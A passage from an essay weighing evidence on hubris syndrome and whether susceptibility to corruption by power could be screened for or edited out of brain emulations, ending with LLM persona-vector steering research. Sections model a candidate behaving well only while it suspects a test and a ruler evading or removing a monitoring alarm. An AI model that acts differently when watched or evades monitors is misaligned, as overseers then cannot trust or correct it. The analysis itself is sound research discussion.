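Magyari and colleagues acknowledge that people of high status generally say "we" more, perhaps because they think more about the group. They answer this objection by citing studies that found a difference between hubristic leaders and others of similar rank. One of these, *Linguistic Markers of CEO Hubris* (2019), found systematic differences in speech between chief executives classed as hubristic and other chief executives. Akstinaite, Garrard and Sadler-Smith (2022) then explored whether machine learning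 could recognise such markers in *Identifying linguistic markers of CEO hubris*.

Such a program can be only as accurate as its labels. If analysts called some executives hubristic because their companies had failed, the program may learn how executives talk when their companies are in trouble. To test it convincingly, researchers would record leaders' speech before they gained power, use the program to predict who would change, and years later have raters who had not seen the predictions judge the leaders' conduct.

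### Whether the diagnosis is valid

In 1970, the psychiatrists Eli Robins and Samuel Guze proposed five ways to check whether a diagnosis picks out a real condition: describing it clearly, finding laboratory evidence for it, separating it from other disorders, following patients over time and studying their families. Many accepted diagnoses don't pass every check, but hubris syndrome does badly on most of the five.

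The description is detailed but loose, as the 280 qualifying sets show. Nobody has established that independent raters would agree on who has the syndrome. Researchers usually test agreement by having several clinicians watch the same interview, but a leader who holds his critics in contempt is unlikely to agree to one. They could instead give raters records of a leader's conduct with names, dates and results removed. This would work better for obscure leaders, because raters could still recognize someone as well known as Thatcher.

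Pronoun counts are the closest thing to laboratory evidence for the syndrome. *Neurobiological and Neuropsychological Perspectives on the Hubris Syndrome* (2025) proposes that the chronic stress of leadership depletes serotonin, dopamine and noradrenaline. This depletion, together with the leader's existing temperament, would disturb decision-making circuits controlled by the ventromedial prefrontal cortex. The hypothesis has to explain why many people with stressful lives and no power never become grandiose.

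Owen's suggestion about dopamine is weaker still. He cites a study of 35 patients with Parkinson's disease, in which patients who took a placebo released dopamine when told there was a 75% chance it was the real drug, but not when told the chance was 25% or 50%. This shows that a strong expectation can affect brain chemistry, but the study did not test the effect of gaining power.

The most serious problem is separating the syndrome from narcissistic personality disorder. In the New York lecture, Owen repeated that he and Davidson did not know exactly how the two were related. Russell quotes him as writing that it doesn't really matter whether hubris syndrome is a separate diagnosis or a subtype of the narcissistic one. But the distinction matters a great deal for premise 1, because a man who was narcissistic at 25 and becomes president at 60 is an example of selection, however badly he governs.

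Those who accept the syndrome can reply that open contempt and extreme self-regard would keep most people from winning an election, so leaders who show these traits in office probably developed them there. That is plausible for a party leader who needs the support of colleagues for decades. It is less plausible for someone who inherits a fortune or appeals directly to angry voters, and some narcissists are charming enough to win elections anyway.

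No systematic study has traced leaders with hubris syndrome after they left office, so Owen's claim that it fades rests on individual cases. Chamberlain died six months after resigning, too soon to show whether it faded. Nixon recovered his health and regained respect as an authority on foreign affairs, but he may also have been recovering from depression and the threat of impeachment.

Family studies of hubris syndrome are hardly possible because few families contain several heads of government. In families that do, such as royal dynasties, the relatives share an upbringing as well as genes, which makes the effects of the two hard to separate.

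### Illness, politics or hindsight

Neither DSM-5-TR, the current American manual, nor ICD-11, the World Health Organization's classification, includes hubris syndrome. This is only weak evidence against it, since cowardice and greed aren't diagnoses either, yet both affect how people govern. In 2011, Russell also thought that the committee preparing the next edition of the American manual was too conservative to adopt the syndrome.

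Some critics object to treating hubris syndrome as a medical problem. In *What makes "a mental illness?” What makes "a new mental illness”?*, MacSuibhne (2009) urged caution in calling it an illness and argued, in a passage Russell quotes, that leaders growing out of control are a political problem. Russell defends Owen by saying that "syndrome" only means a set of signs that tend to occur together and does not commit him to a disease. According to The Psychologist, Owen and Davidson place most hope for prevention in political measures such as the two-term limit on US presidents.

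A letter published in the same year as Russell's article, *The hubris syndrome* (2011), raised the possibility that the syndrome is a normal response of certain personalities to power. It recommended studying tyrants instead of democratic leaders, whom elections and parliaments restrain. Tyrants would probably show stronger effects, but violent selection and the incentive to kill rivals also affect them more than other rulers, so isolating the effect of power would be even harder.

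If the letter is right, the medical label is wrong, but premise 1 may still be true because it doesn't depend on whether the change is an illness.

Hindsight is a greater threat, because several of the features depend on how things turned out. Two presidents might each ignore their generals and send an army across a river. If one wins within a week and the other loses to an unexpected flood, biographers might praise the winner's resolve but conclude that the loser had lost contact with reality and ignored the practical details. Owen's discussion of Bush and Blair centres on their failure to plan for the aftermath of the Iraq war. He admitted he was writing with little historical distance, and Russell left both men out of his account for that reason.

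Owen was also a rival or acquaintance of some of the people he judged. He led a party that opposed Thatcher's, and he had personal contact with Blair between 1998 and 2003. He therefore had information that other writers lacked, but also opinions formed through those relationships. The psychiatrist Simon Wessely asked whether Owen's insights were more telling as a doctor or as a politician, and on the present evidence they were more telling as a politician. His cases are informed observations of how some leaders deteriorated, but they don't establish a distinct condition or show how much of the deterioration power caused.

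### What an editor could learn

If Owen's description is broadly right and the syndrome fades after leaders leave office, something about holding office probably sustains it, and it may be better to change that than to alter the ruler's mind.

But the fact that the syndrome fades after a leader loses power doesn't show that everyone would react to power in the same way. Sunburn fades in the shade, but some people burn far more easily than others. The syndrome could require both a predisposed person and a powerful office, in which case there would be a trait to look for before the person took power.

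Owen's list gives some support to that view. He says the syndrome is more likely the longer and more absolutely someone rules, but time in office doesn't separate his cases from the rest. Chamberlain, who was prime minister for three years, is on the list. Franklin Roosevelt, who was president for 12, is not, and neither is Major, who served more than twice as long as Chamberlain. If Owen's classifications are accurate, people differ in how they respond to similar offices, but the classifications may only reflect which leaders he thought had failed.

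Owen also thinks the syndrome is less likely in leaders who stay modest, remain open to criticism, and have some cynicism or a well-developed sense of humour. Part of this is circular, because a leader who stays modest in office has avoided hubris by definition. Humour is a better candidate, since an examiner could measure it years before a leader takes office and check whether it predicts the syndrome. Even if it does, humour might protect a leader only by keeping honest friends around, so an editor who strengthened it in a ruler with no friends might not make that ruler any less tyrannical.

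An editor should distinguish between a leader who has recovered from hubris syndrome after leaving office and one who has only lost the means to act on it. A retired president has no ministers to humiliate and no army to deploy, so the worst behaviour will stop even if the contempt behind it remains. Observers of a living politician have to guess from memoirs and dinner conversation, but an examiner could compare an emulation's state before, during and after office to see whether its judgement of other people had recovered.

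## Susceptibility and how it might be found in an emulation

A person's susceptibility is how much more harmful their conduct would be with power than without it, other things equal. If Owen was right about Chamberlain and Major, they differed in susceptibility. Premise 2, that the change depends on features people already have, implies that susceptibility varies from person to person and that something in their minds explains why.

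### A model of susceptibility

Let Y be the harm a person does. Let P be 1 if the person has power and 0 otherwise, and let T be 1 if the person has a certain trait and 0 otherwise. Then

Y = a + bP + cT + dPT

Someone with neither power nor the trait (T) does harm (Y) equal to *a*. Power adds *b* for everybody, the trait adds *c* with or without power, and having both adds a further *d*. A person's susceptibility is Y with power minus Y without it, which is *b* + *d*T. The trait is a moderator if *d* is not zero. Circumstances can also be moderators, and legitimacy may be one.

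Suppose *a* is 10, *b* is 2, *c* is 0 and *d* is 8. Ada lacks the trait and Bruno has it. Carl has a different trait, which makes him harmful everywhere, so for him *c* is 8 and *d* is 0.

| Person | Harm without power | Harm with power | Susceptibility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ada | 10 | 12 | 2 |
| Bruno | 10 | 20 | 10 |
| Carl | 18 | 20 | 2 |

In ordinary life, employers, neighbours and former spouses would describe Ada and Bruno in much the same way, because Bruno's trait has no effect until he has power. Carl is easy to spot, but office makes him only 2 points worse, so dampening the trait would barely improve him. Bruno does just as much harm in office as Carl, so voters who elect Bruno instead of Carl don't reduce the harm.

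The measure also counts bad motives that power only reveals. Bruno may be a kind man whom office changes, or he may have wanted to rob people since he was 20 and never had the chance. He scores 10 and then 20 either way. Susceptibility is therefore broader than corruption by power, and an examiner would have to know what Bruno wanted before he took office to tell which kind of man he is.

Nobody can measure a living person's susceptibility directly, because at any moment the person either has power or doesn't. Psychologists compare groups instead. To test whether a trait moderates the effect of power, they subtract the effect on people without the trait from the effect on people with it. With four groups of equal size, this difference is twice as uncertain as the average effect of power, so measuring it with the same precision takes four times as many participants. An experiment just large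 enough to detect an average effect will usually miss a moderator of the same size, and moderators found in small experiments are more likely to be flukes.

### Moral identity and concern for others

Sturm and Antonakis suggest that individual traits may determine whether power has good or bad results. One candidate is moral identity, or how much being a moral person matters to someone's self-image.

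*Does power corrupt or enable?* (DeCelles, DeRue and colleagues, 2012) tested this trait in a survey of working adults and a laboratory experiment. According to Smithsonian Magazine's *Why Power Corrupts*, 173 adults and 102 undergraduates rated how important various ethical attributes were to them. Some participants wrote about a time when they felt powerful, and others about an ordinary day. The undergraduates shared a pool of 500 points with other people, and each could take up to ten. Taking more points improved a student's chance of winning $100 in a lottery but worked against the common good.

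Feeling powerful went with more selfish behaviour in people with a weak moral identity and less selfish behaviour in people with a strong one. In the model, *b* + *d*T would be positive for some people and negative for others, so the average could be close to zero. DeCelles and colleagues also found a likely reason. When they felt powerful, people with a strong moral identity became more aware of the moral side of a decision, and people with a weak one less aware.

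The comparison with an ordinary day is better than the usual comparison with powerlessness, but the experiment still relied on recall priming, and 102 students is a small sample for detecting a moderator. A ruler's own rating of his morals might also be weak evidence. The revolutionary who gave away his inheritance would have said sincerely that fairness and compassion mattered enormously to him.

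A related candidate is concern for other people's needs. Psychologists distinguish people with a communal orientation, who help because others need it, from people with an exchange orientation, who expect something comparable in return. Chen, Lee-Chai and Bargh (2001), in *Relationship orientation as a moderator of the effects of social power*, predicted that power would make communal people think of responsibility and exchange-oriented people think of their own interests. They used words as cues to power in one study and cues in the surroundings (a large chair behind a desk would be one) in the other two. The results of all three fitted the prediction.

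Findings that rely on subtle cues are weak evidence, however, because priming has replicated poorly. Also, no participant in the three studies had to give up anything comparable to what a ruler gives up by being fair.

Culture may shape these associations. According to Nautilus, cues to power made European Americans think of words about entitlement but made Asian Americans think of words about responsibility, and feeling powerful made the first group more selfish and the second less selfish. These averages are weak evidence about any one candidate. But if people learn what power is for, a wiring diagram alone would probably not show all of their susceptibility.

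### Leaders who controlled real money

In *Leader corruption depends on power and testosterone*, Bendahan, Zehnder and colleagues (2015) tested leaders with pay decisions instead of essays or cues. They randomly appointed 162 of 478 business students in Switzerland as leaders and let each decide how much the leader and the followers would be paid. Leaders had either one follower or three. Compared with a default split, an antisocial option gave the leader 50 more points and cost the followers 60 in total. Some leaders also had a very antisocial option, which gained them 150 points and cost the followers 180. The table gives the estimated chance that a leader chose either antisocial option.

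| Followers | Three options | Four options |
|---|---|---|
| One | 39% | 59% |
| Three | 61% | 78% |

Leaders were randomly given more or less power, but their incentives and the loss to each follower also varied. The fourth option tripled the reward for selfishness. The ordinary antisocial option took 20 points from each of three followers instead of 60 from one, because the three shared the same total loss. A leader who would never take 60 points from one person might take 20 from each of three without any change in his character.

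In a second experiment, 168 leaders made 15 decisions in three stages. Beforehand, all participants said what a responsible leader should do. Only about 3% chose the antisocial option, and Bendahan and colleagues told everyone this result. They then gave 72 randomly chosen leaders two more followers in the second stage and the very antisocial option in the third. The other 96 leaders kept one follower and three options throughout.

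Most leaders broke the rule they had endorsed. Among leaders who had not called the antisocial option responsible, 47% of those with low power never chose it in the last two stages, compared with 19% of those with high power. For leaders who gained power, the estimated chance of choosing an antisocial option in all five rounds of a stage rose from 20% to 25% and then to 39%. For the others, it stayed at around 14%.

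Honesty, as measured by a personality questionnaire, predicted how leaders behaved at the start (*c*) but had no clear effect on how much power changed them (*d*). Honest leaders began better and then deteriorated about as much as the rest. This is hard to reconcile with the result on moral identity, which seems a similar trait. The experiment with real money deserves more weight, although with only 72 leaders in the high-power group it could easily have missed a moderate effect. There was also no clear sign that power affected people differently according to sex, age, extraversion or earlier selfishness.

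### Testosterone

Testosterone did seem to moderate the effect. Bendahan and colleagues measured it in saliva before the experiment and again on the day, and the two measurements correlated at 0.85, so it was a fairly stable trait. On their statistical model's scale, power increased the growth in antisocial choices by 1.91 for leaders whose testosterone was one standard deviation above average and by 0.81 for leaders one standard deviation below.

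These figures fit the model of susceptibility, with susceptibility equal to 1.36 + 0.55T, where T is a leader's testosterone in standard deviations from the average. Power made leaders worse at both testosterone levels. Testosterone accounts for the smaller part of the effect, since about 70% would remain if a leader at the higher level had average testosterone.

In *Power Increases the Socially Toxic Component of Narcissism*, Mead, Baumeister and colleagues (2018) looked for a change of attitude behind this kind of conduct. They told some of their 192 participants that they would be the boss in a group task, with the right to instruct and evaluate the others and divide the money. They told the rest that everyone would have equal control. While waiting for the task, participants filled in questionnaires about their current feelings and their willingness to misuse power, for instance by taking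 credit for a subordinate's idea. The task never took place, so no one exercised the power they had been promised.

Among participants with high testosterone, the prospect of being boss raised both willingness to misuse power and entitlement, the sense of deserving special treatment. It raised neither among participants with low testosterone. But an effect can reach statistical significance in one group and miss it in another even when the groups hardly differ, so the proper test compares the two effects. If testosterone made no difference, chance would still produce a gap at least as large as the observed one about 9% of the time for entitlement and 4% for misuse. The manipulation was also mild. Bosses rated their feeling of power at 63 out of 100, compared with 55 for the others.

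The two teams defined high testosterone differently. Mead and colleagues compared women with women and men with men. Bendahan and colleagues used the raw level and adjusted for sex, because the men in their sample had more than five times as much testosterone as the women. A woman near the top of the female range would count as high in the first study and low in the second. The studies' findings agree in direction, but neither study replicates the other, and a cautious examiner would not reject anyone based on them. In the study by Mead and colleagues, finger length, which some researchers use as a substitute for measuring testosterone, was unrelated to the hormone and did not moderate the effect of power.

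The body makes most of its testosterone outside the brain, so a brain scan would not capture the supply, and engineers would have to choose a level for the emulation's simulated blood. A candidate who passed an examination at one level might respond differently at another, and whoever controlled the setting could change it afterwards.

### Brain circuits for rank and reward

Neuroscientists have found circuits that affect social rank in mice. When two mice meet head-on in a narrow tube, one usually backs out, and researchers use these contests to work out a group's ranking. They have moved mice up and down the ranking by strengthening or weakening synapses in the medial prefrontal cortex. In people, brain scans suggest that gaining rank in a game engages some of the same reward regions as winning money.

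This makes it a little more plausible that an examiner could find something in an emulation's brain related to power. But a mouse that wins a tube test has shown dominance and may control nothing that the loser needs. An animal can also enjoy winning without treating the loser badly. An examiner looking for susceptibility would need to find a circuit whose response to power makes conduct worse, and nobody has identified one in people.

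### Screening for malevolence

Althaus and Baumann (2020), in *Reducing long-term risks from malevolent actors*, propose screening candidates for malevolence rather than for susceptibility to corruption by power. They define malevolence by four overlapping traits: Machiavellianism, narcissism, psychopathy and sadism, which is pleasure in other people's suffering. Mild versions of these traits are common, and they are concerned with people who have at least some of them to a very high degree. They consider it crucial to screen the first people to be uploaded, because early emulations could greatly influence everything that follows.

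Susceptibility is how much power would corrupt a person, whereas malevolence is already present before they rule. A man who is kind now but would become cruel in office would pass even a perfect test for malevolence. An openly malevolent woman may have low susceptibility because she is already about as bad as she can be.

The screen would address a different problem from dampening. In the invented country, office corrupted 18 of 120 rulers, and another 30 had been disposed to abuse power from the start. A perfect screen would keep out the 30, leaving 18 abusers among 90 rulers, or 20%, compared with 25% under perfect dampening. The experiment by Bendahan and colleagues gives some support to treating the two problems separately. Low honesty, which tends to accompany psychopathy, narcissism and Machiavellianism, predicted how corrupt leaders were at first but not how much more corrupt they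 became.

The distinction is harder to draw for malevolent people with good self-control, whom Althaus and Baumann consider the most dangerous. Impulsive psychopaths commit crimes and get caught, but patient ones may charm their colleagues for decades and do nothing terrible until it is safe, so their record looks like Bruno's. Conduct therefore can't distinguish a patient sadist from a decent man whom power will corrupt. Examining their brains might, because the sadist already enjoys other people's pain before he holds any power.

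Althaus and Baumann want tests that candidates can't manipulate, because clever candidates can lie in questionnaires and interviews, and can deceive or bribe the friends an examiner consults. Brain measurements might reveal pleasure, or an absence of distress, at the sight of suffering. But researchers need known cases to develop such a test, and known psychopaths are mostly those who got caught or needed treatment, so the test could miss more careful psychopaths. Governments could also misuse the tests to brand their opponents psychopaths.

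### What complete recording would add

An examiner could in principle record the state of every modelled neuron and synapse in an emulation at every moment. This record would be far more detailed than a brain scan, which averages over huge numbers of cells.

Researchers could learn even more by giving power to only one of two copies of Bruno. The difference in the copies' conduct would be an estimate of his own susceptibility, which no experiment on living people can provide. Repeating the comparison would reduce the influence of chance.

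The recordings could also help to show whether power corrupted the copy or revealed a wish it already had. If the copy takes a bribe while in power, the examiner could look for a wish to take bribes in the recordings from before it had power, supposing anyone knew what such a wish looks like in Bruno's brain.

### Knowing which activity matters

A human brain has roughly 86 billion neurons, so after a week in office the copy with power would differ from its twin in a vast number of ways, nearly all irrelevant to corruption. For example, it would have met more people, slept less and learned the details of its job. Recording more data would reveal more differences without showing which ones were relevant.

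To find out which ones matter, the examiner would have to intervene, for example by rerunning the week while holding some group of neurons at the activity they showed in the twin without power. If the copy then refused the bribe, those neurons probably contributed to taking it. But they might not be specific to corruption, since holding back the neurons that let Bruno understand the offer would also stop him from accepting it.

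A disposition that nothing has yet triggered may also be hard to detect, because it may produce no activity to record and exist only as a pattern of synaptic strengths. An examiner could read the whole pattern without knowing what it would do. The examiner would have to wait for power to trigger it, and even a clear response, such as Yudkowsky's surge of pleasure, would be ambiguous. A new health minister, for example, may be thrilled because she can humiliate her old rivals or because she can repair the hospitals.

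A marker that works in one person may also fail in another, because two people who learned the same weakness might carry it in different patterns of connections. Examiners would need many emulations whose conduct in power they already knew, but they would have to assess the first candidates before any such collection existed.

### Candidates who know about the examination

Experimenters already have to worry about what participants suspect. Asking leaders whether they felt powerful might have influenced them, so Bendahan and colleagues had 90 other people judge how much power each version of the game gave. Mead and colleagues used a cover story, and only two participants expressed substantial suspicion. A candidate for ruling a country would be far warier than a student waiting for a group task. Every copy made after the candidate agreed to the examination would also remember agreeing to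 it.

Suppose a copy thinks there is a probability *q* that its power is only a test. If the power is real, abusing it would gain G. If it is a test, abuse would cost the copy L, perhaps because the examiner would reject the candidate. A copy that cares only about these outcomes will abuse power when

(1 − q)G > qL

If *q* is 0.99, abuse is worthwhile only if the gain is more than 99 times the loss, so a thoroughly selfish candidate could behave perfectly in a thousand tests. After several years in real office, with the army obeying and no sign of an examiner, *q* might fall to 0.01, and abuse would be worthwhile even if the gain were only a fiftieth of the loss.

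With a complete recording, an examiner might see that the copy was thinking about being tested, but only if the examiner could recognise the thought. The examiner could also use a copy saved before the candidate had heard of any examination, though that copy would still need a believable explanation of how it came to be running a country.

### From minutes to decades

Even a copy that fully believes in its power may show little about how the mind would behave in the distant future. *Notes on the Psychology of Power* warns that most experiments in this field use small, unrepresentative samples and small shifts in power. The leaders in the longer experiment by Bendahan and colleagues made 15 decisions, had at most three followers and earned no more than about $98, while a ruler may make decisions for 40 years and control the food supply of millions of people.

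The simple model can't extrapolate from the laboratory to a presidential palace, because P is only 0 or 1. Suppose instead that P can vary, and is 1 in the laboratory and 10 in the palace. If power adds 2P points to a person's harmful conduct, it adds 2 in the laboratory and 20 in the palace. If it adds 2P², it still adds 2 in the laboratory, but 200 in the palace. No experiment at P = 1 can distinguish these two possibilities.

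The candidates' ranking could even reverse over a longer time in office. Suppose now that office makes Bruno 10 points worse on the first day and no worse after that, while Ada gets worse by one point a year. In an hour's test, Bruno would look dangerous and Ada incorruptible. After ten years, both would be 10 points worse. An examiner who chose Ada for a 40-year term would have chosen the worse ruler, because she would do about twice as much additional harm as Bruno over that time.

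A fast emulation could be tested for much longer, since it might live through 40 years in office in a few months of real time. But it would need a country to rule, with ministers who flatter it, generals who might betray it and crowds who cheer. The emulation would probably notice if simple programs played these people. Other emulations could play them instead, but they may be able to suffer, and the examiner would be putting them under the rule of a possible tyrant.

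One simulated reign would not be enough either, since a ruler's character may depend on whether a war breaks out or a trusted friend dies. If a candidate would become a tyrant in one reign out of 50, an examiner who ran 20 independent reigns would miss this about two times in three.

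## What dampening would change in a mind

Suppose an examiner concludes that a candidate is decent now but would govern cruelly after a few years. An editor then has to alter the candidate's mind so that power corrupts it less. The results of such an edit are conjecture. The nearest evidence comes from drugs that shift people's moral choices and from language models, in which researchers have already located and suppressed character traits.

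### Simulated drugs, direct edits and saved copies

*Responses to catastrophic AGI risk* (Sotala and Yampolskiy, 2015) describes how an emulation could edit its own code, take simulated drugs, try out changes on copies, and go back to an unmodified copy if a change went badly.

A simulated drug would act wherever the real one does, so it might change sleep and appetite along with the trait the editor wanted to dampen. But its effects would be partly familiar from living patients. A direct edit could change only one synapse, but the editor would have to know which one.

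Restoring a saved copy of a mind undoes changes to the mind but not what it did in the meantime. If a ruler has started a war, restoring last year's copy of the ruler doesn't end the war. This makes saved copies more useful in testing than in government.

In *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms*, Shulman (2010) expects that most experiments of this kind would leave an emulation mentally ill or cognitively impaired, and that a few might make it more productive. Sotala and Yampolskiy point out that human brains did not evolve to be easy to modify, and that it may be hard to find a set of changes that drastically improves one.

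Dampening is less ambitious in one respect, since it doesn't have to make an emulation cleverer, but it is harder to test. An experimenter can measure an emulation's productivity within an hour, while an editor may have to simulate a whole reign to learn whether an emulation has become less corruptible.

Trial and error also produces false successes. If an editor tries 1,000 useless edits and each has a 5% chance of passing the examination by luck, about 50 will pass. A second examination with fresh copies would cut these to two or three, but it wouldn't remove an edit that had only made the copy better at recognising examinations. Shulman adds that some changes may depend on the quirks of the emulation in which experimenters found them, so an edit that works in one candidate may do nothing for the next, or make them ill.

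An editor with these tools could try at least four things: weaken the pleasure of power, prevent the ruler's caution from falling, keep the ruler's responses to other people at their earlier level, or leave the ruler's motives unchanged and add an alarm.

### Weakening the pleasure of power

An editor who accepts Yudkowsky's evolutionary account would look for the surge of pleasure that comes with unchecked power and reduce it. The review by Sabey and colleagues gives this some support, because it found that feelings accounted for most of power's indirect effect on behaviour. If giving orders no longer felt good in itself, a ruler would have less reason to give needless ones and might find it easier to resign.

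But a ruler also needs rewards to do good, and many of the same cells may serve both purposes. *Chronic escitalopram in healthy volunteers has specific effects on reinforcement sensitivity* (Langley, Armand and colleagues, 2023) shows what can happen when a drug weakens the influence of rewards in general. The researchers gave 66 healthy volunteers either a placebo or escitalopram, a common antidepressant, for an average of 26 days. On two learning tasks, rewards and punishments had less influence on the choices of the escitalopram group. On one task, for example, they were less likely to repeat a choice that had just been rewarded. The drug did not measurably affect their memory, attention or mental flexibility.

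Langley and colleagues connect this with the emotional blunting that patients on such drugs often report. A ruler with severe blunting could do well on every intelligence test and still let a famine relief plan lapse, because thanks and complaints mattered little to it. Real control might then pass to a deputy who still enjoyed having it.

Dopamine, a brain chemical involved in reward, seems a more direct target. In *Dissociable Effects of Serotonin and Dopamine on the Valuation of Harm*, Crockett, Siegel and colleagues (2015) gave 86 volunteers either a placebo or levodopa, which the brain turns into dopamine. They then made 172 choices in which they weighed money for themselves against mildly painful electric shocks, some to themselves and some to an anonymous stranger. People on the placebo wanted more money to shock the stranger than to shock themselves. Levodopa reduced this difference,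 and people who took it gave the stranger about ten more shocks on average than people on the placebo.

The experiment is weak evidence that less dopamine makes people kinder. It only raised dopamine, and chance alone would produce a reduction at least this large about one time in 25. Too little dopamine also causes the stiffness and slowness of Parkinson's disease, so an editor could not simply turn it down everywhere.

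An examiner could test the edit by giving power to an edited copy and an unedited one. If the edited copy felt no thrill but treated its subordinates as badly as the unedited copy did, the thrill had accompanied the bad conduct without causing it. The edit could also fail by weakening pleasure in general, not just the pleasure of power, which would show if an edited copy with no power stopped playing the piano, which it used to love.

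### Keeping caution from falling

An editor relying on approach-inhibition theory could try to keep an emulated ruler's sensitivity to threat and disapproval at its level before the ruler took office. The ruler would then still feel the unease that stops most people from shouting at a waiter, even though no waiter could retaliate.

Experiments with lorazepam, an anti-anxiety drug, suggest that unease restrains people a little. In *Negative emotionality downregulation affects moral choice but not moral judgement of harm*, Martinez, Chou and colleagues (2024) gave 41 volunteers lorazepam on one day and a placebo on another. They read dilemmas in which harming one person would save a larger number. When the harm required physical contact, such as pushing a stranger, the volunteers approved of it 33.6% of the time on the placebo and 40.3% on lorazepam. Each session had ten such dilemmas, so each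 person approved of about two thirds of one more harm on the drug, on average.

This replicated another team's earlier finding, although Martinez and colleagues did not register their plan in advance. In a second experiment, with 31 new volunteers, the drug changed what people thought they might do more than what they thought someone else might do. It seems to have affected their restraint more than their principles. The same may be true of the leaders in the experiment by Bendahan and colleagues, who broke a rule that most of them had endorsed.

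These results don't show that calm makes people cruel, since someone who agrees to push a stranger to save five others may be thinking mainly of the five. Approval of harm without contact, such as flipping a switch, fell from 63.9% to 48.3% on lorazepam, though this could be chance. Martinez and colleagues cite studies of propranolol, a heart drug that lowers emotional arousal, in which people became more averse to harming others. If two calming drugs push moral choices in opposite directions, an editor can't rely on a general rule about fear and would have to find the reaction that restrains this particular ruler.

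A likely drawback of dampening is indecision. In their review *How serotonin shapes moral judgment and behavior*, Siegel and Crockett (2013) describe an experiment on people in a negative emotional state. These people were more likely than others to say that harming one person to save many was impermissible, but they were also more likely to say that not harming the one was impermissible. A ruler with the same tendency could reject both evacuating a city and leaving everyone where they are.

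Even an edit that kept sensitivity constant could leave the ruler much more frightened. A shopkeeper might receive one threatening letter a year and a president 50 a day. A president who reacted to each letter as the shopkeeper does would be afraid nearly all the time, and frightened rulers may imprison people they suspect. An editor could try to let the fear of assassins fall while preserving how much a friend's criticism hurts, if the brain keeps the two separate enough.

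An examiner could count the orders of each kind that edited and unedited copies of a mind sign. The edit has failed if the edited copy signs fewer orders of every kind, including those for vaccination campaigns, or if it signs more arrest warrants.

### Holding responses to other people steady

Power may also make people less moved by others, although the evidence is weak for perspective-taking and only somewhat better for compassion. Before a candidate takes office, an editor could record how strongly they react to other people's suffering, then keep the reaction at that level. This might help a well-meaning president who has stopped picturing the people who use a remote clinic, but it would not help with a manipulator, who has no compassion to preserve.

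Citalopram, an antidepressant that prolongs serotonin's action between brain cells, can make people more reluctant to cause harm. In *Serotonin selectively influences moral judgment and behavior through effects on harm aversion*, Crockett, Clark and colleagues (2010) compared it with a placebo and with a drug that acts on a different brain chemical, in 24 volunteers according to NEJM Clinician. Volunteers on citalopram were less willing to approve of harming one person to save several, but only when the harm was emotionally vivid, as in pushing a man off a footbridge to stop a runaway trolley.

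Crockett and colleagues also tested citalopram in their experiment with money and electric shocks, on a separate group of 89 volunteers. The table shows how much money people would give up, on average, to prevent one shock.

| Who would get the shock | Placebo | Citalopram |
|---|---|---|
| The volunteer | 35p | 60p |
| A stranger | 44p | 73p |

These choices had consequences because a computer picked one at the end and carried it out. A rise of about two thirds after a single dose is a big effect, and the effect was larger in people who received more of the drug for their body weight.

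But people's protection of themselves increased about as much as their protection of strangers. Siegel and Crockett had proposed in 2013 that serotonin makes people care more about what happens to others. The later result suggests that it strengthens a general dislike of harm. A ruler with a stronger dislike of harm might be gentler with prisoners and also more anxious about its own safety.

*Normal Human Variation* describes the objections of the philosopher John Harris, who doubts that drugs can improve moral conduct and puts more trust in education, example and moral reasoning. He has discussed the citalopram study several times, in which people became less willing to harm one person even to save more. Philosophers disagree about whether to push one person off a footbridge to save five, but governments can't avoid choices of this kind. Suppose a president must either open a dam, which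 will drown ten people in a village she visited yesterday, or let the river drown 200 people in towns she has never seen. If an edit made her respond more strongly to the ten people she remembers, her compassion could lead her to keep the dam closed and let the 200 drown.

The same partiality could protect the corrupt. In the ultimatum game, one player offers to split a sum of money, and if the other rejects the offer, neither gets anything. The volunteers in the 2010 study rejected fewer unfair offers on citalopram, possibly because rejecting an offer hurts the person who made it. A ruler might likewise keep a thieving minister to avoid hurting someone he deals with in person, even though the minister is robbing people the ruler doesn't see.

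According to Siegel and Crockett, nearly all of citalopram's effect on moral judgement came from people who scored high in empathy. There were only 24 volunteers, or about a dozen in each group, so this could easily be a fluke. If it is true, the edit would mainly help candidates who are already high in empathy, and they need it least.

It is also unclear how long the effect lasts. Langley and colleagues found no effect on moral judgement after about 26 days of escitalopram, the active part of citalopram. Their study could have missed a moderate effect, and Siegel and Crockett cite another study in which two weeks of citalopram made people less selfish in a game.

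An edited copy might become kinder to everyone it met while its written orders hurt as many strangers as before. To catch this, an examiner would have to measure how the copy's orders affect people it never meets.

### An alarm that leaves motives alone

Yudkowsky noticed his own surge of pleasure and sat still until it faded. An editor could help an emulated ruler do the same by adding a monitor that compares its brain activity with patterns recorded while other copies were abusing power, and warns it when the two are similar. The monitor would leave the ruler's nerve, pleasures and fears unchanged. This approach assumes that power corrupts people partly because they don't notice it happening.

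If corrupt decisions are rare, false alarms are a serious problem. Suppose a ruler makes 10,000 decisions a year, of which 20 are corrupt. If an alarm goes off for 90% of the corrupt decisions and 2% of the honest ones, it will go off about 218 times a year, and only 18 of those warnings will be correct. A ruler who gets four warnings a week, eleven out of twelve of them wrong, will probably stop paying attention. A less sensitive alarm might produce ten correct warnings and ten false ones, but it would miss the other ten corrupt decisions.

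The alarm also depends on the ruler wanting to be good. A ruler whose motives have changed may treat a warning as a nuisance and have the monitor removed. It could also learn to avoid setting off the alarm, for instance by hinting at what it wants and never asking its ministers how they achieved it. An engineer could send the warnings to a court or parliament instead, but the protection would then come from a limit on power rather than a change in the ruler's mind.

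Researchers have a method for testing such an alarm in language models. *Persona Vectors in Games (2026)* measures a trait in three ways. Another model rates how strongly each answer expresses the trait, and the researchers measure the matching signal inside the model and record what the model does, such as how many dollars it shares. An alarm would use only the internal signal, so it would fail if a ruler's choices got worse while the signal stayed the same.

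### Persona vectors in language models

The internal signal in that work is a persona vector, which Runjin Chen and colleagues introduced in 2025. As a language model generates a response, it turns text into long lists of numbers called activations. To find the vector for a trait such as sycophancy, or telling users what they want to hear, researchers average the activations for sycophantic answers and subtract the average for ordinary answers, as the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback (2025)* explains. Adding the resulting direction to the model's activations strengthens the trait, and subtracting it weakens the trait.

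*Safety Side Effects of Preventative Persona Steering* (Tang, Murillo and colleagues, 2026) tested the method on three small open models and two traits, sycophancy and hallucination (making things up). The trait levels started between 4% and 34%, and subtracting the vector while the model wrote brought them all below 6%. Coherence stayed at or above 89% in five of the six cases but fell to 40% in the sixth.

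They also tried a method closer to protecting a candidate before they take office. They trained the models on examples of sycophancy or hallucination, which raised the traits to between 89% and 100%. In other runs they added the vector during this training and removed it afterwards. They reasoned that a model would learn less of the trait if the vector already supplied it. The table gives the results with the strongest dose, and how often a standard set of attempts to get harmful help from the models succeeded.

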